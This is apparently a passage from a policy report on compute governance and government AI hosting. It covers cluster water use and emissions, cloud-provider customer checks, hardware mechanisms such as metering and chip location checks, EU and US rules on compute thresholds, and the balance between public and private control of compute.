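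Syed and colleagues modelled the water use and carbon emissions of a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. With evaporative cooling, the cluster would use 34.3 million litres of water a year in the United Arab Emirates and 22.9 million in India. Immersion cooling, which submerges the equipment in coolant, would cut the Emirati figure to under 0.6 million litres. The same cluster would emit 13,795 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on India's electricity grid, 1,964 on Kenya's and 412 on Sweden's.

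Applying the Indian figure to all 34,381 IndiaAI GPUs gives about 770 million litres of water a year, or 0.5 per cent of what Indian data centres used in 2024. This assumes that every chip resembles an H100, runs all year and uses the same cooling. Location matters more than the national total, because a single site can strain a dry district even when the total looks small. Syed and colleagues conclude that no country can maximise AI sovereignty, environmental protection and affordable resources for its citizens at once, though their results suggest that good cooling and siting can greatly ease the conflict. They also favour small models over training frontier models where resources are scarce, which suits an agency that mainly needs to draft letters and search its rules.

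Public compute is meant to make governments less dependent on AI companies, but it can also subsidise those companies. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) observe that vendors now sell "sovereign" AI factories, clouds and models, and can therefore define sovereignty in terms of their own products. They compare this with the concessions that gave Western oil companies control over production in the Middle East. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the oil companies extracted a resource from their hosts, while AI companies bring one in. They recommend measuring how much technology passes to the buyer. For a public cluster, that could mean counting the local engineers who can run it without the vendor.

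## How these controls relate to proposals for governing frontier compute

A national supercomputer that a benefits agency uses to fine-tune its assistant could also train a model large enough to fall under the EU's strictest rules for AI developers. FedRAMP certificates, assurance levels and data residency rules do little to address that kind of training, because they concern how secure a service is and who controls its host. Compute governance proposals try to address it through the chips. They use several of the same tools as government hosting, including identity checks, location checks and attestation, but for a different purpose.

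### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues group the proposals by what they would let a government do: know who is developing advanced AI (visibility), influence who gets the computing power for it (allocation), and stop those who break the rules (enforcement).

Under proposals to give governments visibility into frontier compute, cloud companies and developers would report large training runs, and chipmakers and resellers would record each transfer of an advanced chip in an international registry. Regulators could also get some indication from a cluster's network traffic of whether it is training a model or answering users, without opening anyone's files. A cluster that answers users needs a constant internet connection, while one training a model mostly reads data stored on site.

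Public programmes such as EuroHPC already allocate compute. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could also give priority to defensive uses, such as cybersecurity, so that defences are in place before the threats arrive. Several states could also pool their chips in a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre.

The simplest form of enforcement is for a cloud company to cut off a customer. Other forms would build the limits into the chips. Chips could have slow links between them, which would prevent anyone from combining them into a large cluster, or could stop working unless a regulator renewed their licence. For the riskiest training runs, several parties might each have to sign before the chips would start. The paper calls such hardware enforcement "highly speculative", and its 19 authors disagree about which mechanisms would be desirable.

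### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Because developers of the largest models often rent the machines they train on, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between regulators and developers, as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. A provider would keep the models secure, record how much computing power each customer uses, check what customers say about their work, and refuse or withdraw access when the rules require it.

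A check on a customer would have four steps:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that are large enough to train a frontier model.
2. It verifies the identity of any customer who asks for one, including who ultimately owns the customer.
3. The customer declares what it will run.
4. The provider compares the declaration with the pattern of use and investigates if they differ.

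Providers already collect most of the data they need for billing and maintenance, such as the number of chips, the hours used, the power drawn and the traffic between machines. These figures also show the most computing power a customer could have used.

Recognising a training run from such data is harder. In published tests, software told ten types of AI workload apart with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high in practice. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs a year, 10 of them frontier training runs, and its software classifies both kinds correctly 95 per cent of the time. It would catch nine or ten of the frontier runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Developers who want to hide a run could also split it among several providers.

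Providers also have a conflict of interest when they train models themselves, as Google does, or invest in the developers they would have to check, as Amazon has in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and possibly licences for the providers.

The scheme would barely affect the benefits agency. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models over a network and focus on customers who rent enough chips for frontier work. They connect the scheme to government hosting through security, citing FedRAMP as an example of the standards that regulators could set for providers whose machines can train frontier models.

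### Which hardware mechanisms are ready

Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and graded each by how close it was to use. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research, while those that need research lack working prototypes. The grades reflect one researcher's reading of published work, so secret projects may be further ahead. The table lists the main mechanisms and their status in early December 2026.

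| Mechanism | Ansari's grade | Position in law or on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Deployable now | US law |
| Reports of training compute | Deployable now | EU law uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP; the duty under the 2023 US order has ended |
| Providers' usage and billing records | Deployable now | Routine commercial practice |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term | US rule for foreign customers proposed in 2024 |
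| Chip location checks | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research | In a US bill close to passage |
| Attestation of what a training run did | Needs research | Chips on sale offer attestation for confidentiality |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research | Nvidia's H100 has counters, but not tamper-resistant ones |
| Off-switches and remote disabling | Needs research; remote disabling is also politically speculative | Designs only |
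| Joint control of training runs by several parties | Speculative | No prototype |

Metering would count the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters that do this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to falsify the count. One published design would instead spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block would control a piece of essential circuitry and count down an allowance that only a digitally signed licence could top up. Each would use up to 40,000 transistors, for a total of up to 400 million, or half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion.

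The delay is a bigger obstacle than the space. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. Even if chipmakers started now, metering would not be widespread before about 2032, and the chips in today's national clusters would never have it.

### What has become law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. Commerce proposed a rule for cloud companies in early 2024, but President Trump revoked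 the order in January 2025.

Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report. So although the EU's threshold is binding, its regulators depend on developers to tell them when they have crossed it.

Export controls have recently moved towards identity checks. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, a Commerce Department rule has required licences since 19 November 2026 for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. An operator may also need a licence before it starts serving such a company with chips it already has. To follow this rule, a European supercomputing centre with covered chips would almost certainly have to find out who owns its largest commercial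 users.

The Chip Security Act would introduce location checks. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on the final text of this one.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for detecting illegal diversion on covered chips sent to a foreign country. Commerce could choose among several methods, including on-site audits and location signals sent by the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". The objection is sound, because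 an operator who knows the date of an inspection can move chips in time for it.

The industry disputes whether chips can report their location reliably. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Ansari's grade supports Foster on the software side. Ansari cites an estimate that the checks would need a few dozen servers around the world and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

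The committee's text refers to chips in "a foreign country", which would include the Netherlands. A Dutch ministry might then have to let its new chips report to an American system or admit auditors. A chip in an air-gapped installation could not respond to a signal from outside, so Commerce would have to accept another method for that chip or refuse the sale.

### The same tools in hosting and in compute governance

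Compute governance is concerned with what a developer is building. Government hosting rules are concerned with whether a public service is secure and dependable.

| Tool | Question in government hosting | Question in compute governance |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Which employee opened this file? | Who owns the company renting thousands of chips? |
| Location check | Can our courts and inspectors reach the data? | Has the chip gone to a country that may not have it? |
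| Attestation | Can the provider read or alter the agency's work? | Did the developer train the model as it claimed? |
| Off-switch | Can anyone abroad stop the service? | Can a regulator stop a dangerous training run? |

The benefits agency's single sign-on identifies each caseworker every time she opens the assistant. A cloud company's identity check would cover the agency as a whole, mainly when the agency requested a large number of chips. Neither would have established each user's nationality, which was the question that the US directive of June 2026 raised about Anthropic's models.

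Reporting on customers could also make foreign governments more wary of American clouds. Under the rule proposed in 2024, American cloud providers would have had to tell Washington when another country's ministry trained a very large model on their machines. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such oversight could affect US providers' sales to foreign public bodies. They want other countries to adopt the same rules, partly so that developers do not move to places with weaker ones.

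The software check estimates a chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a coded message from a server whose position is known. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip can be at most c × t ÷ 2 away, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres of the server. Network delays can only make the chip seem further away than it is. To make it seem nearer, a smuggler would need something like a copy of the chip's secret key on a machine close to the server.

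A location check accurate to 300 kilometres could show that a chip in Amsterdam is not in Shenzhen, but it could not prove that the chip is in the Netherlands, because Brussels and Cologne are also within 300 kilometres of Amsterdam. Using several servers would narrow the area but leave doubt near a border. A residency rule also covers disks, backups and logs, which may be kept elsewhere. Still, the check would add evidence of the chip's location, which confidential computing normally lacks.

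**Attestation.** When the benefits agency rents a protected server, it checks the chip's signed report before releasing its data because it distrusts the provider. In compute governance, the regulator would check the report because it distrusts the developer. A developer might prove that it ran a certain safety test, left out a prohibited dataset or stayed below a compute limit, without showing its code. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that providers could not yet verify such details without seeing the customer's code or data, and Ansari still classes this use as needing research.

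One reason is scale, since the protected servers that Asad and Grunseid tested had eight chips, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Another is that the party under inspection may own the machine. A cloud company would risk its reputation by attacking its own hardware, but a government that trains a model in secret may have a national laboratory that can open up the chip. Ansari argues that the goal should be for tampering to leave traces that an inspector could find, as in nuclear inspections, rather than perfect protection, because even a capable state cannot take apart thousands of chips one by one.

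The two sets of controls conflict over remote shutdown. Level 2 of the EU's proposed scale rules out remote shutdown by a state outside the EU. A cloud service on chips that needed regular permission from an American regulator would struggle to meet that requirement, however good its other safeguards. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote disabling for this reason, so the designs he reviews require approval from several governments. Nobody has worked out in detail how that approval would work.

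### How quickly a national cluster reaches the thresholds

The time a cluster needs to reach a training threshold is

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40 per cent utilisation, performs 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. It reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table applies the same chip speed and utilisation to clusters of other sizes.

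| Cluster | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 chips, the most that Apertus used | 71 days | 706 days |
| 10,000 chips | 29 days | 289 days |
| 25,000 chips, a smaller EU gigafactory in its first phase | 12 days | 116 days |
| 40,000 chips, a larger one | 7 days | 72 days |

The assumed speed is close to that of an H100, which Sastry and colleagues put at 990 × 10¹² FLOP per second. Their assumed utilisation of only 30 per cent would raise the 29 days to 39 and the 289 days to 390. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. At Sastry and colleagues' speed, about 38,000 would be enough, so published estimates of this kind can be far off even when they use the same chip.

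Ordinary public uses stay far below the thresholds. Training the larger Apertus model used a little under two-thirds of the compute set by the EU threshold. If the benefits agency used 50,000 GPU hours to fine-tune its assistant, it would use about 7 × 10²² FLOP on the same assumptions, less than 1 per cent of the threshold. Answering caseworkers' questions would add nothing to that total, because the threshold counts training, not everyday use.

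A national cluster of 10,000 chips can therefore train a model past the EU's compute threshold within a month, yet be well below the size at which Executive Order 14110 asked companies to report clusters. The order's reporting threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 such chips.

The threshold also becomes a weaker sign of risk over time. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold in 20 months, so raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶, as some researchers recommend, would restore its original position for less than two years. Developers can also stay below a threshold through distillation, or by giving a model more computing time when it answers. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, and that regulators can still use compute to find their developers.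 Their argument supports a threshold that moves with the frontier, but the EU's does not adjust automatically.

### Whose rules bind the state

If a European government used its 10,000 chips for a month to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act would place the duties on the model's "provider", which in the Act roughly means the developer. The definition expressly includes public authorities and agencies, so a government is not exempt merely for being one. The duties apply only if the government places the model on the market, which includes supplying it free of charge.

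A ministry might argue that it never did so, because only its own officials use the model. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, makes some allowance for models used purely internally if they do not affect people's rights. A model that drafts benefits decisions would be unlikely to qualify. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so the ministry's argument would be weak.

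The Act's real exception is for AI systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act also leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. Intelligence analysts could therefore use a system built on the government's model without being covered by the Act, but the Act would apply if a benefits agency used the same weights. The government makes the initial decision about which uses are for national security, and outsiders would find that hard to check.

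The European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models, would also be in an awkward position if the government trained its model on a EuroHPC machine. It would be supervising a member state's use of a computer that the EU had helped to pay for through a body on whose board the Commission sits. Heim and colleagues worry about cloud companies that own a share in the developers they check, and a public version of that problem deserves the same outside scrutiny.

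Outside the EU, the supplier's conditions may restrict a government more than any AI law does. The United Arab Emirates has no duty under the EU AI Act for a model it uses only at home, but its clusters depend on American export licences with security and reporting requirements. Britain relies on developers voluntarily having their models tested, so a government that trained a model for its own use would have to choose to submit it.

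### Whether more national clusters make verification harder

Each additional state with a large cluster gives international inspectors another site to visit, and inspection is harder when the government owns the cluster. Cloud companies can act as intermediaries because they are usually separate from the developers they report on, but a government that trains a model on its own machines is both developer and provider, and may also be the regulator. Ansari points out that checks run through cloud companies miss machines that an organisation operates for itself. Sastry and colleagues warn that government data centres, especially military ones, may be particularly sensitive to disclosure.

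States could also split a training run among themselves. If four allies each trained part of a model, each might stay below 10²⁵ FLOP on its own territory, and inspectors would have to compare records from all four to notice. Training across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but newer methods need much less communication. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one project whose machines synchronised only every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

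A good counterargument is that a country with no advanced chips has nothing to declare, nothing to open to inspectors and little influence over the rules. Ansari cites research that finds countries in the "Compute Desert" have few prospects of using compute governance to influence AI. A country with a large cluster can set conditions for anyone who trains there and offer access to its site in return for access to others'. It also gains engineers who know what a training run looks like, and an inspectorate would need to recruit such people.

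Secrecy about computing power can be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues cite the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure in the United States to build more. Governments that suspect one another of secretly training powerful models might react in the same way. A joint project could reduce this suspicion if members gradually increased their contributions, because larger contributions would make it harder for any member to also run a hidden project of similar size. But states would need to trust one another enough to start.

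Government clusters differ in how hard they would be to inspect. EuroHPC's machines add little difficulty because they are civilian and their locations and sizes are public. The planned gigafactories would need closer supervision, since each could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in two to four months, but the seven sites in the first phase are a manageable number. Defence clusters would be the hardest, because governments have the least reason to open them, yet they are the clusters a treaty would most need to cover. Building more civilian clusters would not change that, although it might give more governments a reason to demand access to defence clusters.

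### Private power and public power

Outside China, three American cloud companies own most of the data centres that can train large models. Public control of compute could limit their power. Sastry and colleagues argue that private projects have weak legitimacy once their decisions could affect everyone, and suggest that an international project answerable to many democracies would have a better claim to make those decisions. Public compute also gives universities, start-ups and agencies computing power that no company can cut off.

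Public control has its own dangers, which Sastry and colleagues describe in detail. A registry of chips or a record of who trains what could help a repressive government find its critics. Large companies might persuade regulators to write rules that keep out smaller rivals. A remote off-switch would also attract hackers, who could use it to shut down computing power that hospitals and banks depend on. The directive of June 2026 showed how far one official's order can reach.

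The benefits agency example shows a domestic risk of state control. Suppose the state owns the cluster, trains the model and keeps the logs, and ministers want the assistant to search claimants' social media for signs of fraud. A commercial supplier might have refused. Its usage policy is a weak protection, as the Claude Gov case showed, but it gives someone outside the government a reason to object in public. When the state supplies itself, only courts, parliament, auditors and officials willing to speak up can object. In a country where these checks work well, this may be enough.

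Garrido-Merchán proposes a third arrangement, in which the users of a shared resource govern it together, rather than an owner or a regulator making the rules. For a supercomputer, this could mean a council of universities, agencies and companies that votes on access and permitted uses. This would address one complaint about public machines such as Discoverer, whose users have no formal say over policy. The arrangement suits chips less well than data or software, because computing time used by one group is unavailable to others, and because the state would still pay for the electricity and could end the funding.

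Another way to spread power is to require signatures from several governments before a large training run. No single government could then permit a run alone, but each could block one, and Sastry and colleagues note that systems with many vetoes often stop useful projects along with harmful ones. Such a system could be justified for a few exceptionally dangerous training runs, but it would make no sense for a ministry that wants to fine-tune a model on old letters.

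How much power a government should have over compute depends on what users can do if it refuses them. A start-up that fails to get time on a public supercomputer can still rent chips elsewhere, so governments can allocate compute quite freely without threatening anyone's independence. A company has no such alternative once a regulator disables its chips. Enforcement therefore needs published criteria, quick appeal to a court and prior approval from the legislature. Sastry and colleagues also recommend that governments use advance controls only for risks that justify them and review the list of controlled technology regularly.
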